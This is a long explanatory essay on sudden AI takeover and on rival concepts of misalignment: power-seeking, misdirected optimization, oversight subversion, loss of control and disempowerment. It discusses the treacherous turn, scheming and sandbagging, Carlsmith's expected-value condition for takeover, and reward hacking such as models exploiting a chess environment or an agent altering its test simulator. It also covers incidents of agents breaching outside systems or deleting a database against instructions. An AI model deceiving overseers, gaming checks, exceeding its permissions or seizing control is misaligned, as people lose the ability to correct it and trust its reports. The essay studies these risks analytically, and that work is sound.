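# Sudden AI Takeover as the Shared Example of Rival Concepts of Misalignment

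## The sudden takeover case, step by step

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its builders wanted. Many researchers think that such a gap could end in catastrophe if the system is capable enough, but they describe the danger in different ways. Some write about AI systems that gather power, some about people losing control, and others about systems that undermine their overseers, humanity losing its say over the future, or machines that competently pursue the wrong objective. Whichever description they favour, they tend to use the same example, the sudden takeover case, in which a single superhuman AI with a wrong goal behaves well for as long as people could still stop it, then takes control of the world quickly and permanently.

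The fear of an AI takeover is nearly as old as the computer. In a 1951 speech quoted in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, the mathematician Alan Turing said thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and might one day take control. The best-known account of how that could happen while the people in charge saw nothing wrong is in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

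### From the sandbox to the strike

The scenario begins well before any AI capable of a takeover exists. AI systems run trains, cars, factories and military vehicles, and now and then one of them fails badly: a driverless truck hits oncoming traffic, or a drone fires on civilians. Investigators trace the accidents to poor judgement by the software. Engineers make the software smarter, and accidents fall. People conclude, from good data, that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

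Then a research group makes progress on general machine intelligence. It keeps its "seed AI", an early system that can improve itself, inside a sandbox, which is a closed computing environment for testing. The AI behaves cooperatively there, and more so as it becomes more intelligent. By this point anyone who urges caution is in a weak position, because earlier alarms about automation proved false, large industries depend on the technology, and many people believe national security does too. Researchers have worked toward this moment for most of a century, and the sandbox results are as good as they could be. The researchers release the AI. Once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation" and starts to reshape the world according to its own values.

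Bostrom named this switch the treacherous turn. The test data in the story are accurate, but the extrapolation from them is wrong. More intelligence improves behaviour up to some level of capability and increases danger beyond it, and every observation comes from below that level. More clean tests in the sandbox would only add observations from the same range. A spotless record is therefore compatible with a coming turn, but the argument does not establish that a turn is likely.

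### Six features

The story bundles together six features that could, in principle, come apart:

- One agent: a single AI does all of this, and no rival system is strong enough to check it.
- A wrong goal: the AI pursues something other than what its makers intended.
- Good behaviour while weak: during testing and early use, the AI acts as its makers hope.
- A decisive strategic advantage: the AI gains a lead in capability so large that no one can stop it from taking over.
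- A sudden strike: the change from cooperation to takeover is abrupt, and people get no useful notice.
- A permanent result: people never regain control.

The AI's decisive strategic advantage is the most important feature of the case. It explains why the AI strikes when it does, why resistance fails and why the result lasts. Without it, the remaining features describe a system that misbehaves, perhaps with terrible consequences, and that people then shut down. The wrong goal matters almost as much, since an AI with the same advantage and the intended goal would use its power to serve people. Suddenness seems less essential. Without it, the case starts to resemble gradual handover, in which decisions and economic roles slowly shift from people to many AI systems.

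### Two routes to the turn

Bostrom described two routes to the treacherous turn, and only one involves lying. Readers often remember only that one, though he warned against reading the idea so narrowly.

On the strategic route, the AI already has aims that its makers would reject, and it understands its position. It cooperates so that it can survive and gain strength until it can act openly. The plan can also work if the AI doesn't survive. Bostrom imagined an AI that expects its programmers to replace it with a system that has a similar goal if they terminate it. To conceal its aims, such an AI might deliberately malfunction in an interesting and reassuring way. The engineers would shut it down, study the failure and believe they had learned something valuable. They would then place more trust in the next system, which would carry the original goal forward.

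*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) restated the strategic route in terms of modern machine learning. A "schemer" is an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. It needs to understand its training process and have goals that extend beyond the period of activity that training rewards. Carlsmith gave a subjective probability of about 25% that using standard methods to train a goal-directed model, somewhat above human level and aware of its own situation, would produce one that performs well in substantial part for this reason. He also gave reasons for doubt. Training might keep changing the AI's goals however well it performs, in which case hiding them would gain it little. A schemer also has to work out when to cooperate and when to defect, and this extra work may lower its performance and so count against it in training.

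On the discovery route, the AI need not start with a hidden aim. Bostrom's example is an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only in roughly the way everyone intended, by answering questions helpfully, showing a delightful personality and making money. Its performance improves as it grows more capable. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would meet the goal more fully and reliably. Its goal has not changed, and its earlier helpfulness was sincere in the sense that it was the best way the AI could find to pursue that goal. By Carlsmith's definition this AI was not a schemer, because its good performance was not a means to gaining power later.

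What happens next depends on how powerful the AI is. If it already has a decisive strategic advantage when it thinks of the electrodes, it acts at once, and any attempt to stop it fails. There is no period of deception in this case. An interrogator with a perfect lie detector would have found nothing the day before, because the AI had not yet had the idea. If the AI lacks that advantage, it may hide the idea until it gains one, and once it starts hiding it, the discovery route looks like the strategic one.

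### Five concepts, one story

The five ways of describing the danger correspond to five concepts of misalignment, and researchers who start from different concepts will notice different parts of the story first.

Power-seeking means acquiring resources, influence or freedom from interference because they help achieve many different goals. This concept draws attention to the decisive strategic advantage, the largest concentration of power in the story. Misdirected optimization means competently pursuing an objective that differs from the intended one. Here the focus is on the wrong goal, and the electrodes are a nearly perfect example.

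Oversight subversion occurs when an AI undermines the means by which people watch, correct or shut it down. Someone using this concept focuses on the AI's good behaviour while it is weak, and suspects that it is performing for the testers. On the discovery route, that suspicion would be mistaken for a while. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system, although definitions differ on whether it must be permanent. This concept draws attention to the sudden strike, when people try to intervene and find that they cannot. Disempowerment is people's loss of the ability to run their own lives or shape the future of society. It draws attention to the permanent result of the strike.

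None of the five starts from there being only one agent. Having a single agent makes the story easier to tell, but it has been the hardest feature to keep in recent retellings.

### The case since 2014

A survey from August 2020 gives a reasonably direct measure of how seriously specialists took the case in the years after the book. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent it to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a comparably permanent ruin of humanity's future, and divided the probability among several scenarios. In the results, published in 2021, they gave an average of about 16% to takeover by a single AI "as described in 'Superintelligence'", 16% to a scenario in which many AIs learn to seek influence and later fail catastrophically, and 18% to one in which AIs pursue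 easily measured goals at the expense of what people care about. War and deliberate misuse together received 26%, and the remaining quarter went to "other".

Respondents varied widely around those averages. For the single-AI takeover, a quarter answered 5% or less and another quarter answered 20% or more. About 69% had lowered their estimate for it since their first year in the field, though perhaps only because they had come to rate other scenarios higher. The numbers don't measure how likely a catastrophe is, and they predate ChatGPT. Later surveys have tended to ask experts how probable disaster is rather than which scenario would cause it, and no comparable newer figure seems to exist. The survey is therefore best read as historical evidence that even people who worked on these risks saw the famous case as one candidate among several.

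Sudden takeover is still the case that people dramatize. AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that trains a model called Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. The training cannot distinguish honest claims from claims that merely look honest. Agent-4 ends up with the goals of advancing AI research and gaining knowledge and influence, and has almost no concern for human preferences. It does most of its work as instructed but quietly underperforms on research that might expose it. Staff find hints of this. Agent-4 gets better at some safety research tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been trying to do them badly, and probes of its internal activity detect thoughts about deception and takeover. But a Chinese competitor is two months behind, and a committee votes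 6–4 to keep using the model.

In the darker of the scenario's two endings, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser across the US government, helps start a huge build-up of robots and weapons, and then makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. The two AIs design a replacement for both of them, Consensus-1, and present it to the world as a peace agreement. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in major cities, and most people die within hours.

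All six features survive, some only barely. The "one agent" is at first a collective of several hundred thousand copies and later a merger of two rivals, and the good behaviour is visibly imperfect. The timing changes most. Within the story, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of controlling their own future, but the killing starts some two and a half years later because Consensus-1 improves its odds by waiting. The loss of control and the strike happen together in Bostrom's version but are separate events here, and by the time of the strike nobody is left in a position to resist. A follow-up scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), moves further from the original by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind.

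Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stayed closer to the single agent in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their AI, Sable, illustrates the strategic route. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a comparison of the book with a video version, Sable's makers give it a set of mathematical problems that includes the still unproved Riemann hypothesis. Sable could prove the hypothesis, but it solves only a few of the other problems because a proof would attract too much attention. In an online note, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version from those they found plausible. They found a direct leap to superintelligence entirely plausible too, but expected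 readers to find it less believable.

In September 2026 the argument reached the general public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at 10% (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within days the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown in AI development (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

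In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), cited a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could, in 6 to 12 months, take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This differs considerably from the 2014 case, because the swarm consisted of many agents, it misbehaved while it was still weak, and a botnet is not permanent rule over the world. But the two arguments share a central step: if a system's capability increases while its motives stay the same, at some point nobody can stop it.

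Several of the experts in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) disputed that step or the motives behind it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, judged a takeover of the internet unlikely anytime soon, because the most capable models need massive data centres and few places could host an escaped copy. Anthony Aguirre, of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thought that an AI might rent or hack outside hardware, after which its makers could no longer unplug it. They disagree about how near anything like a decisive strategic advantage is, and new evidence about hardware and model size could shift that disagreement.

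Vishal Misra of Columbia University objected to talk of "rogue" AI. In Misra's view, the agents did exactly what they were trained to do, in a sandbox with very lax security, and they communicated with one another because training had rewarded it. This is a fair reply to anyone who pictures a machine in rebellion, but a much weaker one to the discovery route, where the AI also does exactly what its goal specifies, including the electrodes.

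## Power-seeking and misdirected optimization in the takeover

Power-seeking and misdirected optimization both trace the takeover to the AI's goals, the first because power is useful for almost any goal and the second because the AI has the wrong goal. Bostrom's example of an AI that makes people happy by implanting electrodes in their brains fits both concepts. The AI's makers never intended the electrodes, and an AI that wants them to stay in place has a reason to stop anyone from removing them.

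### Power as a means

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) loosely defines power as whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. In today's world, this includes money, computing power, energy, social influence and staying switched on. Other environments have other forms of power. When OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps, the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could use them. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, but controlling the objects helped both teams.

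Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same intermediate things. Bostrom's list, which follows earlier work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Carlsmith applied the idea to misaligned AI, arguing that a capable AI that understands its strategic position and makes plans in pursuit of a problematic objective should, by default, also seek power in ways its designers did not intend.

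Carlsmith treated this as an empirical claim that could have exceptions. Developers will penalize any power-seeking they can see, so training might produce an AI that pursues a bad objective but never considers plans for gaining power. He doubted that this would be easy, because such an AI would have to keep overlooking how useful power would be, even though its own model of the world makes this plain.

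Power-seeking worried Carlsmith more than other misbehaviour because it makes mistakes hard to correct. Suppose an AI runs an electrical grid for two towns, and a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. People in town B may suffer badly, but the AI does not hack into extra computers or resist the engineers who come to replace it. The harm is limited by the power the AI already has, so Carlsmith did not see it as a threat to humanity's whole future. He made the same point about nuclear accidents, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not actively resist the clean-up.

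### When a takeover is worth attempting

An AI can find power useful without trying to take over the world. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith set out what has to be true before a rational AI would try.

Some of the conditions concern planning. The AI must be able to search over plans and choose between them, and its behaviour must come from that process. A language model might be able to plan well and still not choose its words by predicting their consequences. The AI also has to be consistent enough to carry out the plan it chose, and its search has to include a takeover plan, an option most people never consider when doing an everyday task such as fetching coffee.

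To have a reason to take over, the AI must also care, at least in part, about causing some outcome in the world, because power is useful for causing outcomes. And it must care about a period long enough for it to take over and then use the power. A takeover that would take a month doesn't help an AI deliver coffee that is due in five minutes. Carlsmith considered this a weak point in the classic arguments, which often assume an AI that cares about the entire future. Asking an AI to make money over the next year gives it a reason to look about a year ahead.

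An AI that meets all these conditions still needs incentives that favour takeover. Carlsmith divided them into five factors:

- p, the AI's estimate of its chance of success
- A, its ambition, meaning the value it places on the world after a successful takeover
- I, its inhibition, meaning how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing
- F, the value it places on trying and failing
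- B, the value it places on its best peaceful option

He assumed that the AI weighs these roughly as an expected-value calculation would. On that assumption, it attempts a takeover if

p(A − I) + (1 − p)F > B

Suppose an AI slightly prefers the world after a takeover (A = 100) to the peaceful alternative (B = 90), mildly dislikes the means (I = 5) and strongly dislikes failure (F = −200). If its chance of success is 0.999, an attempt is worth 0.999 × 95 − 0.001 × 200, or about 94.7. That is more than 90, so it attempts the takeover. If its chance is 0.9, an attempt is worth 85.5 − 20 = 65.5, so it refrains. It breaks even at a chance of 290/295, or about 0.983.

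The AI has the same values at 0.9 as at 0.999. If its capabilities grow until its chance of success passes 0.983, it switches from cooperation to takeover without any change in what it wants. This is the strategic route to the treacherous turn. The break-even point itself depends on the other four numbers:

| Change to the invented example | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.983 |
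| Failure is less bad (F = −20) | 0.957 |
| The peaceful option is worse (B = 50) | 0.847 |
| The AI dislikes the means more (I = 10) | None; even certain success is not enough |

In the last row, the AI's scruples are strong enough that A − I is no greater than B, so it refrains even if it is certain to succeed.

A decisive strategic advantage simplifies the calculation. The chance of success is close to 1, so how bad failure would be hardly matters, and the inequality reduces to A − I > B. Carlsmith pointed out that the classic argument also assumes the AI can take over very easily in many different ways. Such an AI can look for a way that its inhibitions don't cover, much as a person who would never rob a bank might keep the extra notes when a cash machine pays out too much. If it finds one, I falls to almost zero, and the AI needs only a slight preference for the world it controls.

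Bostrom could therefore imagine an AI taking over the world after someone asks it to make at least one paperclip. It could use the world's resources to keep checking that the paperclip exists and to make spares. Carlsmith found the silliness of the example instructive because it shows that Bostrom imagined the takeover would take the AI almost no effort.

Even that small preference for takeover is not guaranteed. A person might accept a flourishing kingdom as a gift but not want it if the only way to win it were to destroy it with nuclear weapons. An AI that needs allies with different values would have to share what it wins. An AI may also care about several things at once. Carlsmith gave the example of someone who wants to make one paperclip and spend the week with their family. That person has little reason to spend a month hacking and building to become slightly more certain of the paperclip,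 because they would lose the week with their family.

In a later essay, Carlsmith thought it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive strategic advantage if capabilities rose very fast. He did not think it obvious, because many somewhat weaker AIs would exist by then, and some of them might be working on security against the new one. He argued that if takeover is difficult, getting from "power would be useful" to "the AI will try to seize it" requires a much more detailed case.

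### Do most goals lead to takeover?

The most developed philosophical objection to the power-seeking argument concerns that same step. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separated three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate. The weakest is that some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The strongest is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The takeover argument needs the strongest claim, but much of the literature defends only the weakest.

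Thorstad's own example is a bank robbery. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. In terms of the inequality, success is certain and I is large.

Several mathematical results seem to offer a way past this. Thorstad (2024) examined two of them in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the better-known one in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states that each carry a reward. The power of a state is roughly the best total reward the agent can expect to collect from that state onward, averaged over the reward functions it might have. Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of shuffling rewards among the states, keeping more options open is at least as good as keeping fewer.

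A small example shows how most reward functions can favour avoiding shutdown. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down, a single state it can never leave, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. If three different rewards are shuffled among the three states, the highest lands in the room two times out of three, and the agent then does best by avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad accepted the mathematics but not the conclusion people draw from it, since an agent can avoid shutdown without disempowering humanity. In the theorem, power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which might be to benefit people or save the whales. Turner and colleagues suggested that such agents would go on to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but only as a conjecture.

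Thorstad also objected to counting states. He replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has ten states, the highest reward is there in ten cases out of twelve, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there and stay. If a sophisticated agent would notice that ten ways of counting sheep are much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the original argument about shutdown loses its force. If the agent would not notice, developers have an easy way to keep it harmless.

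Another problem is that developers do not hand out rewards at random. If we randomly shuffled the correct moral ranking of the things a person could do on meeting an old lady, most of the resulting rankings would favour something other than helping her, such as mugging or insulting her. But that does not mean a reasonably decent person is likely to mug her.

The other result Thorstad examined is by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. Their model divides the universe into regions and lets an agent move resources between them. The agent strips resources from a region it doesn't care about whenever this helps it achieve its goals elsewhere, and even from a region it does care about if the gain is large enough. Thorstad found this plausible but unsurprising. How much the agent cares about the region where people live is an input to the model, and the proof gives no reason to expect designers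 to set it low.

The best reply to the 2024 paper so far is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney modelled an agent that makes a series of choices leading to a final outcome. Its preferences are randomly generated, with no built-in bias towards any outcome. The agent counts as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over those outcomes.

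Tarsney proved that when one position lets the random agent do everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position than the weaker one. If the more powerful position's range of options extends past the weaker one's in every direction, the agent chooses the more powerful position with probability 1. This is because, from there, it can always improve on the best result available from the weaker position by shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Such an agent will even give something up or take some risk to reach the more powerful position.

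Most real choices, however, close off some possibilities while opening others. Neither option then includes all the possibilities of the other, and the theory may not predict which the agent will choose. Tarsney concluded that instrumental convergence is partly true but may not predict much, except for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The result applies best to a sudden takeover, because an agent that could bring about any outcome can do everything that any other position would allow.

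Tarsney's work still does not fully support the takeover argument. It assumes an agent whose preferences are drawn at random, whereas developers try hard to make training nothing like a random draw. Whether a very powerful AI would disempower people depends on how much it cares about them, which neither set of theorems establishes.

Thorstad was fairly optimistic on this point. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent AI that, when told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives tumours to every living person to run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, a language model that was already far from the best available. It refused, on the grounds that its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

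That is good evidence that language models understand what people mean by such a request, but weaker evidence about how they behave when they are trying hard to succeed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites experiments in which researchers told reasoning models to win against a chess engine. Once the models judged that they could not win by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment, even though they could presumably have explained why this was cheating.

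### The wrong objective, pursued well

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a mathematical model of misdirected optimization. It deals with objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the AI brings them about. Such objectives are attractive because a developer can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but that also means the AI may find a method that nobody would have approved.

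The model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The agent chooses a policy, which is a complete way of behaving, and the environment turns that policy into an outcome, possibly with some randomness. A true reward function scores every outcome between −1 and 1 according to the designer's preferences. The designer can't write this function down in full, so the agent works from a proxy reward function, which might come from code, human ratings or written principles. The designer fixes the proxy first. The agent then learns how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

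Marklund and colleagues defined catastrophe using two baselines. One is the best that an agent could do with an uninformed policy, chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. The robot falls over and lies on the floor. It is useless, but the world goes on much as before, so they treated this baseline as the value of the world before any AI arrives.

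The other baseline is an agent that understands the environment perfectly but has an arbitrary objective, unrelated to anything the designer wants. A superintelligent robot that tries to maximize a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world beyond recognition. In the model, nearly all outcomes have a true reward close to zero, so this robot scores close to zero, far below the robot on the floor. A catastrophe is an expected true reward below some threshold between the two baselines.

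Random behaviour is therefore safe, because reaching any of the many terrible outcomes takes knowledge and skill. An agent that knows nothing stays near the ordinary state of the world. A competent agent is dangerous because it knows the environment well enough to reach outcomes far from anything the designer had in mind, and it goes wherever the proxy reward is highest.

In the electricity grid example, a utility company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that runs its grid. An agent that acts at random would struggle even to write a change that the company accepts. Suppose instead that the agent is highly capable and its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because the system shuts down equipment when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, and outages fall. The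 simulation would reveal the danger, so the agent changes the simulator as well. The company's figures look excellent while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. Anyone who foresaw this trick could rule it out, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such tricks to foresee.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the designer's preferences the proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

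information in the proxy ≥ D / a

D, which Marklund and colleagues measured in bits, grows as safe outcomes become rarer and harder to pick out. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and a is the highest of these averages. It appears because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to identify many. For the coding agent, they suggested that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes.

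Those estimates matter because the minimum set by the theorem can be small. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a is one in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5 and the arbitrary objective scores about 0.001. D is then about 4 bits, and the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many photo files. The minimum reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are an extremely small share of all possible ones. This may be true of the real world, but the theorem does not prove it.

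The proof also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the agent learns nothing about an outcome from similar ones. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping similar outcomes, but the groups are still independent. Human preferences have much more structure, and Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o suggests that AIs can learn some of it. The model is more convincing as an account of how competence can turn an error into a disaster than as proof that almost any objective would lead to one.

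Marklund and colleagues limit their analysis to an agent that pursues a fixed objective. They acknowledge that a designer might do better by continuing to correct the proxy or by limiting the agent's capabilities. Many current systems stop learning before release and do not explicitly maximize anything. Some researchers worry that these systems still behave as if they were maximizing something, but the paper does not settle whether they do.

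### Goodhart's law at the extreme

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Maier and colleagues used recent mathematical work on the law to describe how badly optimizing for a proxy can go. When someone chooses among many possible AIs by their proxy scores and becomes more selective, the top scorers may be the best AIs or the ones whose scores are most in error.

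Further selection keeps helping if extremely good AIs are more common than extremely large errors. If large errors are more common, selection may stop helping or start to make things worse, and in the worst case the true value falls without limit. Mathematicians have proved these results only for particular families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues argued that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences are complicated and a proxy can miss them in many ways. They also argued that nobody can predict the point at which selection stops helping, since that would require an exact description of human goals, which developers lack.

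*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) formulates a still more extreme version, the hypothesis that virtually any goal would end in human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. The paper calls this Extinction-level Goodhart's Law and takes no position on whether it is true. The weak form of the hypothesis concerns only unlimited optimization. A quantitative form would estimate how much optimization it takes to cause disaster, which anyone building a real system would want to know.

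Like the Marklund model, the argument for the hypothesis begins with the difficulty of specifying what people value. It adds that an AI can take apart or modify almost anything to pursue its goal, including the bodies and surroundings that people need to survive. People would object, which might give the AI a reason to get rid of them first. Restrictions would fail because a sufficiently powerful AI could act through people, copy itself, disable the restrictions or do something nobody had foreseen.

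Kovarik and colleagues then considered what a formal model would need to test this argument. It would have to represent a world that the AI can dismantle, outcomes that correspond to extinction, and at least one of those four ways around restrictions. The Marklund model is too abstract to qualify, because its outcomes have rewards but contain no people or resources. A model that met these conditions might be too complicated to solve, and the authors raised the possibility that current science cannot detect the danger even if it is real.

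### Where the two concepts part

Neither power-seeking nor misdirected optimization requires the other, but the extinction argument uses both. It starts with a badly specified goal and then relies on power-seeking to reach its conclusion. Maier and colleagues similarly used instrumental convergence to get from a flawed objective to an AI that resists correction.

The coding agent in the Marklund example does not seek power. It needs no extra money or computers, and it has no plan to stop the company from switching it off. It already has access to the software, and it uses that access to raise its score. More generally, the model does not include a struggle for control. The agent chooses from a fixed set of policies, and nobody tries to stop it.

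Carlsmith could describe a misaligned grid as no threat to humanity's future, while Marklund and colleagues used one to illustrate catastrophe, partly because they set different standards. A severe blackout could fall far below the model's safety threshold and still end when engineers restore the old limits. For Carlsmith, a disaster that people can notice and repair is not existential, and power-seeking is the most likely reason they would be unable to repair it.

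Power-seeking can also arise when the reward is correct. Thorstad described an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simple agent for opening chests with keys. The agent learned to pursue the keys as well, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. A far more capable agent with the same flaw might seek power to get more keys. This would still count as misdirected optimization in the broad sense, because the agent's objective differs from the intended one, but fixing the reward would not help.

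Power-seeking is easier to separate from misdirected optimization when the AI has exactly the goal its makers intended. Money and computing power would still be useful to such an AI. Carlsmith noted that a good objective can include limits on which kinds of power-seeking are acceptable, and an AI that sought power within those limits would not be misaligned.

In the takeover case, power-seeking and misdirected optimization describe different parts of the same decision. The AI scores both A and B by its own goal, so if that goal is wrong, it may prefer a world that people would hate. Its decisive strategic advantage makes that world easy to bring about. Without the advantage, an AI with the same wrong goal may do better by continuing its assigned work, and people may face something more like the faulty grid.

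## Loss of control and oversight subversion in the takeover

Loss of control and oversight subversion both concern people's ability to correct an AI, whatever the AI may want. People lose that ability after a takeover, whereas engineers can still repair a faulty grid. The two concepts are easy to confuse in the takeover case because the AI escapes its overseers' control by defeating them.

### What counts as losing control

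Official definitions of loss of control differ a good deal. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, describes scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a set of commitments on general-purpose AI (GPAI) that companies can sign. It is worded more loosely and covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

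The widest definition is in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It counts any one of seven kinds of AI behaviour as a loss-of-control scenario. Four are acting against instructions or programming, departing from operators' rules, changing rules or safety constraints without permission, and operating beyond the intended scope. The other three are pursuing unintended goals, subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms, and otherwise behaving so unpredictably that it harms humanity.

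| | Must the loss be permanent? | Must the AI resist? | Must the AI be superhuman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No, but regaining control must at least be extremely costly | Not by definition, but the discussion focuses on AIs that do | No, but it needs advanced capabilities |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | No | No | No, but it must match or exceed the most advanced models |
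| U.S. Senate bill | No | No, resistance is one of seven sufficient conditions | No |

The takeover case easily meets all three definitions, but none of them requires the loss of control to be permanent. The 2025 edition of the Safety Report came closest, specifying "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that this left it unclear whether cases where recovery is very difficult would count. The 2026 wording includes them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" recovery, and notes that even a permanent loss need not mean extinction. People might survive but have only a marginal role in the world.

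None of the three requires superhuman ability either. The Safety Report lists seven relevant capabilities, including long-term planning, persuasion and self-replication, but experts disagree about which combination would be enough. The definition could cover a large population of AIs no smarter than people, if nobody could contain them. Some researchers do include superintelligence in the concept, according to Stix and colleagues, while Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

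Stix and colleagues used a real accident to show how far the definitions diverge. A coding AI wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. Its users had arguably failed to direct it reliably, which fits the EU wording, but they easily regained control, so the Safety Report's definition excludes the case. Stix and colleagues' reading of the EU Code is fair for that one phrase, but the Code also requires a "systemic risk" to have a significant impact on the EU market, which one lost database probably wouldn't have.

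The Senate bill has no such filter, because only the last of its seven conditions mentions harm to humanity. On a literal reading, a chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator asked for 200 would count as a loss-of-control scenario.

A more recent definition is closer to the EU's. In September 2026 the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The definition comes from a brief on an incident that summer, when agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, identified three conditions present in the incident: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment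 that allowed it.

The Safety Report, whose first-named author is Bengio, sets much the same three conditions. Because people halted the incident, it would meet the report's definition only if regaining control had been extremely costly. Under the panel's wording, the agents could count as out of control for as long as nobody could reliably stop them.

### Active and passive loss

The Safety Report distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they gradually lose control. It focuses on active loss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both as loss of control.

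Accounts of loss of control also differ in how quickly it happens. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) reviewed the term's many meanings in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which applies a method of accident analysis to AI. Some researchers describe a decisive loss, which is quick and overt, while others describe an accumulative one, in which threats and weaknesses build up until something triggers the loss.

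The takeover case is active and decisive, but some passive loss of control can make it easier. In an essay on what it would mean to solve the alignment problem, Carlsmith placed scenarios on a spectrum by how much power people hand over and how much the AIs seize. At one end, an AI that people were only testing for safety escapes from a high-security laboratory and then takes over. At the other, AIs already run the companies, courts and armies when they turn on people. Bostrom's seed AI is fairly close to the laboratory end, although its makers do release it. Agent-5 in AI 2027 is much closer to the other end because it is already a trusted adviser across the US government.

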